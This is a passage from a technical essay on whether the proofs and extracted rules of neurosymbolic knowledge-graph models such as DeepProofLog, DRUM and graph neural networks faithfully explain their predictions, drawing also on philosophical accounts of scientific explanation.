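The paper's example from WN18RR has a related problem. It proves that one word sense, A, belongs to a topic, T. As the tree is printed, A falls under a more general sense, B, so A belongs to T if B does. The proof then derives B's membership from the membership of a third sense, C, derives C's membership from B's, and finally matches B's membership to a known fact. That fact was already available when B first came up, so a shorter proof must exist. The system has a memory that blocks any return to an earlier goal, but a goal is an entire list of atoms, so the same atom can reappear alongside different atoms. The displayed proof is valid, but its detour through C adds no support for the conclusion. The paper does not explain how this proof was chosen or how much it contributes to the score.

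The sum that the program computes also differs from the sum in the definition, because a proof on a branch that the prover skips contributes nothing to the computed score. Jiao and colleagues report that DeepProofLog evaluates only 12,334 rule instances for the whole Family test set, fewer than even the shallowest exhaustive listing in their comparison. This efficiency is one of the system's main attractions, but they do not report how many derivations the prover follows for each candidate.

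In some other systems, one proof or a few come closer to accounting for the score. *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (2018) found that inference in Rocktäschel and Riedel's neural theorem prover can be approximated accurately from its highest-scoring proof paths, so a short list of proofs represents most of what went into the answer. In *Interpretable Link Prediction via Neural-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Castellano Ontiveros, Bonabi Mobaraki and colleagues changed the calculation itself. They considered an earlier family of models not fully interpretable, partly because those models merge the predictions of separate rules through a generic function. Their versions of SBR and DCR, called I-SBR and I-DCR, take the highest prediction instead, so a reader can trace the score back through a single tree.

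DeepProofLog, which shares four authors with that paper, keeps the sum. Taking the maximum instead would be hard to justify, because the probability of each derivation shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. Germany would get 0.10 and end up next to Turkey. A better remedy would be to display enough proofs to cover, say, 90 percent of the score. This would take two proofs for Turkey and Asia in the earlier example, where the score was 0.78, and all nine for Germany.

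### Why asia and not europe

Knowledge-graph completion usually involves ranking candidate entities, so explaining a decision means explaining why one entity ranked above another. This is called a contrastive explanation. A proof of the higher-ranked candidate cannot provide one when the lower-ranked candidate also has a proof.

In the larger graph from the earlier example, Turkey also neighbours Iraq and Iran. Suppose the query is locatedIn(turkey, ?) and the network favours Greece when the goal contains Europe. The strongest proofs for each continent then compare as follows, again with invented numbers.

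| Step | asia, through Iraq | europe, through Greece | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| Choose the neighbour | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Match the location fact | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Product | 0.57 | 0.09 | 6.5 |

Asia wins because of the first row, as the other two slightly favour Europe. If the first probability for Europe were 0.95 instead of 0.10, Europe would score 0.84 and overtake Asia's 0.78, but the proofs for both would be unchanged.

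A geographer would probably say that Turkey belongs to Asia because most of its land lies there. The program has no facts about area, so no proof can contain this reason. A proof also cannot express that more of Turkey's neighbours lie in Asia than in Europe, because each derivation uses only one neighbour. A system that counts the matches of a rule, as DRUM does, could use this comparison. The network may have learned something that corresponds to either reason, but it may equally have learned that entities with vectors like Turkey's tend to be paired with Asia in the training data.

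The table is still more informative than a single proof. It traces the difference to one step, so a developer who thinks the ranking is wrong would know where to look. A system has to show the loser's proofs as well as the winner's, with the probability of each step, to produce such a table. With 200 other candidates, comparing the winner with the runner-up would be a sensible minimum.

### Rejections and the option of giving up

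In the completion experiments, each query comes with 200 wrong candidates, so the model should reject about 200 of every 201 statements it scores. The claim that each classification "is expressed by a proof" fits these wrong statements poorly.

Some wrong candidates have no proof. In the five-clause program, the rule reduces locatedIn(italy, asia) to locatedIn(france, asia), which matches no fact, and applying the rule again fails because France has no listed neighbour. Explaining the score of zero means describing this entire failed search. That takes two lines here, but WN18RR has 86,835 facts and 28 rules, so a description of every failed attempt to prove a statement there could be very long. It would also need to warn readers that a search can fail just because nobody entered the relevant fact.

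Other wrong candidates, like Turkey, have a proof that the model has to outweigh. The probability of the False action counts against them. According to Jiao and colleagues, this action keeps the prover's behaviour probabilistic when only one clause matches and lets the system learn to abandon an attempt early. Both are reasonable aims for an efficient prover, but the action has no body, cites no facts and applies equally to every goal, so when the prover takes it, the record of the attempt contains no reason for stopping.

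The rewards make this more serious. The network loses a point for proving a false statement and nothing for giving up, so the best policy for a false query is to give up immediately. For a true query with a proof, the best policy is never to give up. If the network could follow both policies perfectly, it would sort true queries from false ones at the first step, before the prover had matched a single fact. At that point it would have only the vectors of the query and of the possible next goals, which is much the same kind of information an embedding model uses to compute its score. A statement would still need a proof, but the network would select among the provable statements.

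The paper does not show that the trained model has gone this far. The model's vectors are small, and unseen queries are harder to sort than training queries. But the training objective pushes the model in this direction, and the paper does not report at which steps the model stops. A system could easily display this. The message "Stopped at the first goal with probability 0.90" would show where Turkey's score dropped, but not why.

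### The embedding model underneath

By definition, the score comes entirely from derivations, but in the completion experiments it also depends on the output of RotatE. Jiao and colleagues state that all the logic-based systems they compare, including DeepProofLog, take this output as a prior and learn "a logic-based adjustment on top of it". The definition of success probability does not include such a prior, and the paper gives no formula for combining the two.

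Whether a candidate needs a proof to win would depend on the formula. Suppose the system averages RotatE's score and the success probability. A candidate with a RotatE score of 0.95 and no proof would get 0.475, while one with a RotatE score of 0.30 and a success probability of 0.60 would get 0.45. The candidate without a proof would win, and the premise that every decision has a proof would be false. If the system multiplies the two numbers instead, the first candidate gets 0 and the second 0.18. A proof is then necessary, but RotatE's score determines the order of candidates with similar success probabilities. The prior could also enter earlier, because the paper allows any embedding model to combine the vectors of a relation and its arguments into the vector of an atom. If RotatE were that model, it would affect the probability of every step, while the score remained a sum over proofs.

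The rival systems are clearer on this point. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* defines depth zero as the embedding model's output before any reasoning, so readers can see what the logic adds at each further depth.

Some indirect evidence suggests that DeepProofLog's prior does more than break ties. The DeepProofLog paper gives the number of rules for each graph but not their origin. The link-prediction paper by Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues used graphs with the same numbers of entities, facts and rules, so DeepProofLog probably uses the same rules. The link-prediction paper took its rules from AMIE, a program that searches a graph for regularities, and chose them by confidence. In that paper, I-SBR ranked the correct entity first for 76.3 percent of Family queries and in the top ten for 76.4 percent, so the correct answer was nearly always either first or outside the top ten.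 When the researchers restricted the data to queries that the rules can prove, both figures rose to 100 percent. This suggests that the rules prove about three quarters of the Family queries and that the system has no answer to the rest. For WN18RR, the MRR was 0.382 overall and 0.931 for provable queries, which would put the provable share at roughly 40 percent if the unprovable queries contributed nothing.

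DeepProofLog shows no such gap. It placed the correct entity in the top ten for 99.5 percent of Family queries, the same as RotatE, and for 91.8 percent of WN18RR queries. Perhaps it finds deeper proofs that I-SBR missed. The two papers may also differ in the candidates they rank and in how they treat ties, which matters when every candidate scores 0. But if a quarter of the Family queries really have no proof under these rules, the gap is most likely missing because RotatE answers them, in which case the model returns correct predictions that no proof supports.

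*Distilling KGE black boxes into interpretable NeSy models* (Castellano Ontiveros, Giannini and Diligenti, 2025) described this danger before the DeepProofLog paper, which the same three researchers co-wrote, appeared. It observed that many neurosymbolic systems blend their predictions with opaque embedding models to gain accuracy, "ultimately diminishing their explanatory power". The link-prediction paper similarly says that the earlier models it set out to improve are not guaranteed to use the rules to answer a query, because their predictions depend on an initial embedding score. Both criticisms seem to apply to DeepProofLog as tested, and its paper does not address them.

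### What the completion results can show

Since the adjustment sits on top of RotatE, comparing the two models gives some idea of how much the proofs contribute.

| Model | Family MRR | Family Hits@1 | Family Hits@10 | WN18RR MRR | WN18RR Hits@1 | WN18RR Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.968 | 0.943 | 0.995 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.913 |
| R2N | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.989 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.755 |
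| DCR | 0.975 | 0.956 | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.922 |
| SBR | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.995 | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.935 |
| DeepProofLog | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.834 | 0.784 | 0.918 |

The logic clearly seems to help on the Family dataset. RotatE ranks a wrong answer first in 57 out of 1,000 queries, and DeepProofLog does so in 21. R2N, DCR and SBR also improve on RotatE, so the gain is less likely to be due to chance. Kinship suits logical rules because relations such as "uncle" follow from others almost by definition.

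DeepProofLog and SBR score almost the same on WN18RR. DeepProofLog's MRR is higher by 0.001, and it gets five more answers per 1,000 into the top ten but three fewer into first place. Jiao and colleagues say that both methods outperform the others on this graph, but RotatE alone beats both at Hits@1. The completion experiments used a single random seed because of the computation required. We therefore don't know how much the scores vary by chance, and a difference of 0.001 or 0.003 could easily disappear or reverse with more runs.

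Even from precise averages, we could learn little about a proof's role in any one prediction, but they do put some limits on it. RotatE ranks the correct entity first for 943 of 1,000 Family queries and DeepProofLog for 979, so at least 922 of these must be the same queries. This means that RotatE had already ranked the right entity first in at least 94 percent of the Family queries that DeepProofLog got right. The proofs may have reinforced those answers, but the model did not need them to rank the right entity first. DeepProofLog also got at least 36 queries in 1,000 right that RotatE got wrong.

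On WN18RR the limits are much wider. The adjustment may have turned three correct first-place answers per 1,000 into errors and left the rest alone, in which case the proofs would have almost no influence on which answer ranks first. The averages would be the same if it had turned 216 correct answers into errors and corrected 213 wrong ones, in which case the proofs would have a great deal of influence but be wrong about as often as right.

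The link-prediction paper by Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues reports a simple measure that would narrow this down: coherence, the share of queries for which two models rank the same entity first. On the hardest of three tasks about the location of countries, I-SBR agreed with its underlying embedding model, ComplEx, on 80 percent of queries, while the MRR rose from 0.866 to 0.983. The reasoning changed a fifth of the top answers, and the higher MRR suggests that it mostly improved them. The DeepProofLog paper does not report how often its model agrees with RotatE. Even that figure would not show whether the proof changed a particular answer, which would require running the model with and without the proof.

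### The proof as a true record

The proof that DeepProofLog displays is still a true record of one route the prover took. Every step follows from the rules and facts, the system assigned each step a probability, and the product of these probabilities is one of the terms in the success probability.

But the proof that Turkey lies in Europe is a true record in the same sense, because the prover can take that route and does so about nine times in 100 with the numbers above. The record shows a possible way to reach the conclusion, and the model has such records for statements it ranks low as well as for those it ranks high.

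How much the record explains therefore varies from query to query. In the five-clause program without a prior, deleting the border between Italy and France removes Italy's only proof, and the score drops from 0.84 to 0. In this case, the proof lists exactly the facts the score depends on. Deleting Germany's border with France leaves Germany's score near 0.93, because the softmax divides the probability among the eight remaining neighbours. If the system adds RotatE's score to the success probability, even Italy may still rank first after losing its proof. The printed proof looks the same in all three cases, so we can only tell them apart by testing the model, for example by removing the cited facts.

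Developers could make the record more useful by adding the probability of each step, the proof's share of the total, RotatE's own score and the best proof of the runner-up. The system already has most of these numbers. A reader would then see that Turkey's route to Europe failed at the first step, where the rule had a probability of 0.10.

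## Whether extracted rules match what the model computes

The premise that a proof determines the decision is easiest to defend for a system like DeepProofLog, which uses its rules while computing a score. Several older systems, which their developers also called interpretable, compute only with matrices or vectors and then extract rules from the learned weights. A group of logicians centred on Oxford has since worked out how closely such rules match the models they come from.

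### Rules as products of matrices

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural LP, which stores each relation as an adjacency matrix, a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for every entity. The matrix N for neighbourOf has a 1 in row germany and column france if the graph contains neighbourOf(germany, france), and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying N by the matrix L for locatedIn gives a new matrix, whose entry in row germany and column europe is

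Σ_Y N(germany, Y) × L(Y, europe)

Each neighbour of Germany that is in Europe adds 1 to this sum, so nine such neighbours give an entry of 9. One multiplication applies the neighbour rule to all pairs of entities at once and counts the ways its body matches for each pair.

To learn new rules, a system could give a weight to every possible body. But a graph with 12 relations has 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 bodies of three atoms, and it would need that many weights for each relation in the head. Neural LP instead gives a weight to each relation at each position, which takes only 36 numbers:

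scores = (Σₖ a₁ₖ Mₖ) × (Σₖ a₂ₖ Mₖ) × (Σₖ a₃ₖ Mₖ)

Here Mₖ is the matrix of relation k, and a₁ₖ, a₂ₖ and a₃ₖ are its weights at the three positions. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each of the 1,728 bodies. Each term's coefficient is the product of its three weights, and this product is the rule's confidence. The full system generates the weights with a recurrent neural network and has further weights for mixing rules of different lengths. The extraction procedure of Yang and colleagues tracks these products and lists each rule with its confidence.

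Sharing weights in this way has a cost. Two correct rules about uncles are that the brother of someone's mother is an uncle, and that the husband of someone's aunt is one. To use both, the model needs weight on brother and husband in the first position and on mother and aunt in the second. If each gets 0.5, the model has four rules:

| First atom | Second atom | Confidence | What X is to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
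| brother(X, Z) | mother(Z, Y) | 0.25 | uncle |
| husband(X, Z) | aunt(Z, Y) | 0.25 | uncle |
| husband(X, Z) | mother(Z, Y) | 0.25 | father or stepfather |
| brother(X, Z) | aunt(Z, Y) | 0.25 | uncle or father |

Changing the weights does not solve the problem. The product of the two correct rules' confidences always equals the product of the two wrong rules' confidences, because both products contain the same four weights. At least one wrong rule must therefore have a confidence at least as high as that of the weaker correct rule.

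Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result in *DRUM* and found the pattern in practice. On the Family graph, two of Neural LP's top three rules for "wife" were wrong, and so were two of its top three for "son". One of the wrong "son" rules implied that a person's brother is also their son. The paper's system, also called DRUM, adds up several matrix products, each with its own weights. One product can then hold the rule about the mother's brother while another holds the rule about the aunt's husband, and the wrong combinations get a confidence of zero.

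Two computer science students compared the systems by reading each list of rules until they reached one they thought was wrong. They did not know which system had produced which list. For "sister", DRUM's list had ten correct rules before the first error and Neural LP's had three. For "father" the numbers were five and two, and for "uncle" both lists had six. Sadeghian and colleagues placed both systems in a "fully-interpretable" category because they predict from rules alone, without entity embeddings.

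The students judged whether the rules were true of families. A rule can be false of families and still describe the model correctly. For example, Neural LP gives a man a higher score as someone's son when he is that person's brother. To find out whether a list of rules matches a model, researchers have to compare the rules with the model's predictions.

### Soundness, completeness and the second flu patient

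*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for DRUM. For any set of facts D, let M(D) be the facts the model predicts from D, and let R(D) be the facts a set of rules derives from D.

- The rules are **sound** for the model if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D, so that they never derive a fact the model does not predict.
- The rules are **complete** for the model if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D, so that they derive every fact the model predicts.

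Wang and colleagues call rules faithful if they are both sound and complete. This is more demanding than Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of faithfulness in one respect, because the rules must agree with the model on every possible set of facts. But it concerns only outputs, so faithful rules need not describe how the model reaches its outputs. Whether rules are sound in this sense also doesn't depend on whether they are true.

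DRUM predicts a fact when the fact's score exceeds a threshold β. The usual extraction procedure outputs every rule whose confidence exceeds a second threshold, γ. Wang and colleagues prove that these rules are sound whenever γ is at least β. A single match of a rule's body adds at least the rule's confidence to the score, and no weight is negative, so nothing can lower it. One match of an extracted rule is therefore enough for a prediction. For any γ below β, the procedure extracts unsound rules from some models.

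Completeness is harder because DRUM's scores can depend on counts. In an example from the paper, a model that predicts diagnoses gives contact a weight of 1 in the first position and diagnose a weight of 1 in the second. All other weights are 0, and the threshold β is 1.5. The score of diagnose(alice, flu) is then the number of Alice's contacts who have flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu if Bob and Carol both have it, because the score is 2, but not if only Bob has it, because the score is 1.

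The obvious rule to extract is

diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y)

This rule's confidence is 1 × 1 = 1. No value of γ gives a correct description of the model. With γ at 1.5, the procedure prints no rule and leaves Alice's diagnosis unexplained. With γ at 0.9, it prints the rule, and a doctor would wrongly conclude that the model needs only one infected contact.

A better extraction procedure would not help as long as it produced ordinary if-then rules, which logicians call Datalog. A rule could mention two contacts, Z₁ and Z₂, but nothing in Datalog prevents both variables from standing for Bob. If a Datalog program of any length derives Alice's diagnosis from the facts about Bob and Carol, every step of the derivation still works when Bob's name replaces Carol's in all of those facts. The program therefore also derives the diagnosis from Bob alone, which the model does not.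 Wang and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik had earlier found the same obstacle in Neural LP, where the right settings guarantee soundness but not completeness.

The gap is large in practice. Wang and colleagues trained DRUM on twelve datasets drawn from three knowledge graphs, tried four values of β on each, and extracted rules with γ equal to β. The rules derived at most 6.25 percent of the facts that the model predicted in each of the 48 cases, and none in five of them. These rules are true of the model, but they leave more than nine tenths of its predictions unexplained.

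### The price of a faithful rule set

Adding the condition Z₁ ≠ Z₂ to a rule with two contacts fixes the flu example. Wang and colleagues show that rules with such conditions can describe every DRUM model exactly, and they give an algorithm that finds them. However, the algorithm has to consider every combination of counts across all possible bodies. In a graph with 12 relations, each usable in either direction, there are 24 bodies of one atom and 576 of two. Even if the algorithm only had to consider whether each of these 600 bodies matches, it would face 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 181 digits.

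Explaining only the predictions on one particular graph takes less computation. For each predicted fact, a second algorithm collects the paths between the two entities, up to the model's maximum length, and turns them into a rule. This took less than three minutes on each dataset. The rules are sound, and together they derive all the predictions on that graph, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can have many atoms and may be hard to interpret.

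The other option is to simplify the model. MMDRUM, a restricted version of DRUM, replaces the sums with maxima, so the score of a fact is the confidence of the best single rule that matches. The model then predicts a fact exactly when some matching rule has a confidence above β, and the rules above β form a faithful set. Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues later made a similar change by having I-SBR take the highest prediction. MMDRUM cannot require a second flu patient or combine two pieces of evidence about the same pair, as in the rule that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there. An intermediate version, SMDRUM, does not count matches but still adds the contributions of DRUM's separate products.

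The table shows F1 scores for some of the datasets. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted facts that are correct, with recall, the share of correct facts that the model predicts.

| Dataset | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 v1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| WN18RR v3 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

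The effect of requiring faithful rules on accuracy depends on the dataset. On Family, the model with faithful rules is more accurate, perhaps because short rules capture most kinship relations. On two other datasets in the table, the restriction makes almost no difference, and on the first version of NELL-995 it severely reduces accuracy. The loss on WN18RR v3 comes entirely from precision, which falls from 99.4 to 37.0 percent while recall rises slightly. Because a single match of one rule is enough for the restricted model to accept a statement, it accepts many false statements that DRUM rejects.

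Some developers now describe the mismatch themselves. GLIDR (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) learns rules with branches and cycles as well as simple chains. During training, each place in a rule holds a weighted mixture of relations. Johnson and colleagues state that the model's results in this form are "generally not guaranteed to match those of any particular rule". A user can extract a definite rule and run it instead of the model. The rule then explains the predictions exactly, because it produces them, but this usually loses some accuracy.

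### Steps that match only approximately

The neural theorem provers of Rocktäschel and Riedel build proofs, but their steps are looser than those of ordinary resolution because different symbols can match. Each symbol has a vector, and two different symbols match with a score between 0 and 1 that falls as the distance between their vectors grows. A proof gets the score of its weakest match, and a query gets the highest score among its proofs.

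Suppose a graph contains tradesWith(italy, china) and locatedIn(china, asia), and the vectors of tradesWith and neighbourOf match with a score of 0.8. The prover can apply the neighbour rule to locatedIn(italy, asia) and then match neighbourOf(italy, Y) to tradesWith(italy, china). All the other matches are exact, so the proof that Italy is in Asia gets a score of 0.8.

How misleading the proof is depends on how the system prints it. If the system shows the rule next to the facts, a careful reader will notice that trading with a country is different from bordering it. If it fills the entities into the rule, the proof will cite a nonexistent border between Italy and China. Printing the 0.8 as well would make the proof less misleading, but the reader still would not know why the system treats the two relations as nearly the same. Two relations may have similar vectors because they mean the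 same thing, as grandfatherOf and grandpaOf do, or because moving the vectors together during training improved the scores on other queries.

Approximate matching also makes the existence of a proof much less informative. The match score of two symbols never reaches exactly 0, so almost any statement has some proof. For example, locatedIn(italy, asia) directly matches the fact locatedIn(france, europe), with a score that depends on how similar the vectors are for italy and france, and for asia and europe.

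In these provers, a printed rule can also differ from what the model computes, because the relations in a learned rule are vectors. To print the rule, the program replaces each vector with the nearest named relation. The computation uses the original vector, so the printed rule is less accurate the farther that vector is from the named relation. NLProlog, a later prover, matches symbols by comparing embeddings of text, which is the similarity scoring that Xiaocong Yang calls opaque.

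### Rules for graph neural networks

A graph neural network contains no rules at all. It starts with a vector of known properties for each entity, and each layer updates an entity's vector v with the vectors of its neighbours:

new v = σ(b + A v + Σᵣ Bᵣ × combine(vectors of the neighbours by relation r))

The network learns A, b and the matrices Bᵣ. The function σ never decreases when its input grows, and "combine" takes the sum, the maximum or the mean. At the end, the network predicts a property if the corresponding entry reaches a threshold. To predict relations, some versions also treat pairs of entities as points in the graph.

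In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied R-GCN, a popular network, which they trained with sum aggregation. They added the consequences of simple rules, such as "if R(X, Y), then S(X, Y)", to existing graphs so that the rules would be easy to learn. On one of these datasets, the network classified 99.66 percent of test statements correctly. Yet they proved that no Datalog rule was sound for it, or for any other R-GCN they trained in the standard way.

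The cause is negative weights. A network might add 1 to a score when the body of a rule holds, subtract 0.1 for each neighbour of some unrelated kind, and require a score of at least 0.5. The rule then works for an entity with five such neighbours but fails for one with six. Datalog cannot express this, because adding facts never removes a Datalog conclusion. For any rule, someone can build a graph in which the body holds but extra neighbours push the score below the threshold.

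This result is less damning than it sounds, because soundness requires a rule to hold on every possible graph, including some with thousands of extra facts that the network will never encounter. A rule could hold on all realistic graphs and still be unsound. Morris and colleagues propose looking for more relaxed definitions of soundness. But without soundness, a user who applies the network to a new graph has no guarantee that the rule will hold there.

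If the training procedure sets all negative weights to zero, extra facts can never lower a score, which makes a rule's soundness easy to test. The researcher builds a small graph that contains only the body of the rule and checks whether the network predicts the head. If it does, it will also predict the head in every larger graph that contains the body. The full test repeats this check for the cases in which two variables stand for the same entity. On the dataset with 99.66 percent accuracy, the network without negative weights reached 99.67 percent, and 98 percent of the added rules were sound for it.

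The restriction hurts performance more when the data contain exceptions. Morris and colleagues built another dataset that mixed simple rules with rules of the form "if R(X, Y) and not S(Y, Z), then T(X, Y)". They also trained networks in which at least some of the outputs could never decrease when facts were added.

| Share of outputs that extra facts cannot lower | Accuracy (%) | Simple rules that are sound (%) |
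|---|---|---|
| no requirement | 89.0 | 0 |
| more than 0% | 79.5 | 0 |
| more than 25% | 71.1 | 8 |
| more than 50% | 69.6 | 30 |
| all | 66.9 | 52 |

Many networks decide whether two entities are related by passing the entities' vectors to a scoring function from an embedding model. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends the method to such networks. It proves that a network has an exactly equivalent Datalog program if it has no negative weights, combines neighbours by the maximum, and uses a scoring function whose score never falls when a vector entry increases. RotatE does not meet the last condition, because its score gets worse as the distance between vectors grows, and a larger entry can increase that distance.

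The equivalent programs show that soundness is a weaker guarantee than it seems. If the neighbour rule is sound for such a network, the network must also follow a cruder rule, such as

locatedIn(X, Z) ← neighbourOf(X, Y₁), locatedIn(Y₂, Z)

According to this rule, Italy lies in Asia because Italy borders France and Iraq lies in Asia. The network computes the vectors of italy and asia separately, so its prediction cannot depend on whether the country that borders Italy is the one that lies in Asia. The original neighbour rule still counts as sound, because whenever its body holds, the body of the cruder rule holds too. A system could therefore print the familiar proof about Italy, France and Europe, with a guarantee of soundness, even though the connection through France played no part in the prediction.

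Networks that combine neighbours by the mean are harder to describe. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, show that such a network can predict a property exactly when at least half of an entity's neighbours have it. First-order logic, a much richer language than Datalog, cannot express this condition, so some of these networks have no equivalent Datalog program. But if none of the weights are negative, each prediction has a sound rule. The rule lists the properties of the entity and of everything within as many steps as the network has layers, and it limits the number of neighbours of each kind. The network always makes the same prediction for any other entity that fits the rule.

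Such a rule can do little more than restate the facts of the case. On LUBM, a dataset about universities, the rules had 25 conditions on average. Trying a simpler kind of rule first reduced the average to 11. Even with 11 conditions, a reader still can't tell which of them determined the decision.

The shortest rules were often the most useful. One network had learned that everything is a publication, a rule with no conditions, probably because publications in LUBM have no incoming links. Networks of this type were correct on 91.5 percent of the test statements, so their accuracy gave little sign of the problem. The rule is sound as a description of the model, and a developer can use it to see what to fix.

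Exact agreement is possible on small tasks with a precise definition. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) trained a neural circuit to find which points in a graph lie within six steps of each other. It then extracted a formula from the circuit and proved that the formula matches the intended relation on every finite graph of the kind it studied. This proof relied on knowing the intended relation in advance, whereas nobody has a formula for the right answers when a model completes a knowledge graph.

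### What native proofs avoid

DeepProofLog avoids many of these problems because its rules are given as input rather than extracted. Training cannot combine the first half of one rule with the second half of another, and exact matching prevents the prover from using a fact about trade as proof of a border. The prover also checks that the same country, France, both borders Italy and lies in Europe. Neither DRUM's extracted rules nor a sound rule for a graph neural network offers all of this.

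Suppose a user accepts every statement whose success probability exceeds some positive threshold, and treats DeepProofLog's rules as a description of what the model accepts. Without an embedding prior, the rules are complete, meaning they derive every accepted statement, because a statement with no proof scores 0. But they are not sound, because they also derive statements the model learns to reject, such as that Turkey lies in Europe. If DeepProofLog adds RotatE's score, the rules may not be complete either. DRUM's rules have the opposite fault, incompleteness, when γ equals β.

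MMDRUM's rules are both sound and complete because each rule has one fixed confidence and the best match determines the score. DeepProofLog's learned weights depend on the entire goal, so the same rule can be enough for one statement but not for another. If DeepProofLog predicted Alice's flu and printed a proof through Bob, every step would be valid, but the doctor would still have to remove Carol from the data and rerun the model to find out whether Bob alone was enough.

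## Whether a valid proof gives a good reason

Checking every step of a proof shows that the conclusion follows from the rules and facts. For the proof to give a good reason, the rules and facts should also be true, and they should explain the conclusion as well as imply it. The neighbour rule is not true in general, though it gives the right answer for Italy. A proof from true premises may still explain nothing, as philosophers of science discovered when they tried to define explanation as a kind of proof.

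### Explanation as deduction from laws

The most influential attempt to define scientific explanation came from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they held that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and particular circumstances, subject to three conditions.

1. The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
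2. The premises are true.
3. At least one premise is a law of nature, and the deduction fails without it.

An astronomer can explain where Mars is tonight by deducing its position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's earlier position and velocity. Hempel thought such a deduction gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected. A knowledge-graph proof has the same form, with rules in place of the laws and facts in place of the masses, position and velocity.

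Few mined rules would count as laws, though, because most have exceptions and so are false as general statements. Hempel also allowed statistical laws, provided they make the outcome highly probable. On this view, penicillin explains a patient's recovery if most patients who take it recover. By the same standard, a rule with a confidence of 0.9 might explain a fact, but one with a confidence of 0.3 could not.

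A rule without exceptions may still hold by accident. Hempel's example was that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if this is true, it does not explain why any particular member is bald. Rule miners cannot filter out such accidents, because they only count cases. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) includes a rule mined from Freebase, a large general knowledge graph: if a rocket engine uses hydrogen peroxide as its oxidizer, then NPO Energomash made it. This may hold for every engine in the graph, but another company could build one. Philosophers have not agreed on what separates laws from accidents, so nobody can simply program a miner to keep only the laws.

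### The flagpole and the hexed salt

A well-known counterexample shows that a deduction can meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions without explaining its conclusion. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun, together with the laws of optics, explain the length of the pole's shadow. We can use the same laws to deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

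Surnames give a knowledge-graph version:

surname(Y, N) ← fatherOf(X, Y), surname(X, N)

surname(X, N) ← fatherOf(X, Y), surname(Y, N)

The first rule proves that Wolfgang's surname is Mozart from his father Leopold's surname, and the second proves Leopold's from Wolfgang's. If all fathers and children in the graph share a surname, both rules have a confidence of 1, but only the first gives the reason for anyone's name. The neighbour rule alone can work in both directions. If a graph lists each border both ways, the rule derives Italy's continent from France's and France's from Italy's, although neither country's location explains the other's.

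The other counterexample concerns table salt that a witch has hexed with her wand. All such salt dissolves in water, so from this law and the fact that a sample is hexed, we can deduce that the sample will dissolve. The premises are true and the deduction needs them, but the hex has nothing to do with the result. A knowledge graph can support a rule of the same kind:

locatedIn(X, Z) ← capitalOf(X, Y), hosted(X, olympics), locatedIn(Y, Z)

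This rule proves that Paris is in Europe from the facts that Paris is the capital of France, that it has hosted the Olympic Games, and that France is in Europe. Deleting the fact about the Olympics would break the proof, but Paris would still be in Europe.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that irrelevant premises are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". He proposed that a factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a group A only if it changes the probability of B, so that P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). A rule miner could easily run this test, and it should drop the Olympics condition from the rule about capitals because the rule has the same confidence without it. The test does not help with the surnames, because each person's name changes the probability of the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that different causal structures can produce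 the same statistics. If two factors always occur together, we cannot tell from counts alone whether one causes the other or something else causes both.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants a reason. A flagpole's shadow is excellent evidence of its height but doesn't explain it. An editor filling gaps in a family tree mainly needs evidence, and Wolfgang's surname is good evidence of Leopold's. A pharmacologist who asks why a drug should work against a disease usually wants a mechanism.

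Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, give an example of a path through a graph that connects the drug sunitinib to renal cancer in three steps. Sunitinib is an antineoplastic (anticancer) agent, such agents treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. Nunes et al. call this explanation correct and causal but "not scientifically relevant". The same reasoning would connect any anticancer drug to any cancer, so it gives no reason to choose sunitinib for renal cancer in particular.

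### Conditions that a decision does not need

Idle conditions, as in the Olympics example, are common in decision trees, which many people regard as the most interpretable kind of model. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a case, where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A prediction is usually explained by its path, the list of questions and answers that led to it.

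*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) compares such paths with minimal explanations, which are sets of conditions that guarantee the prediction but would no longer do so if any condition were removed. In one example, a tree is trained to predict when to play tennis. For an overcast day with high humidity, the path lists both conditions, but the tree predicts play on every overcast day, whatever the humidity.

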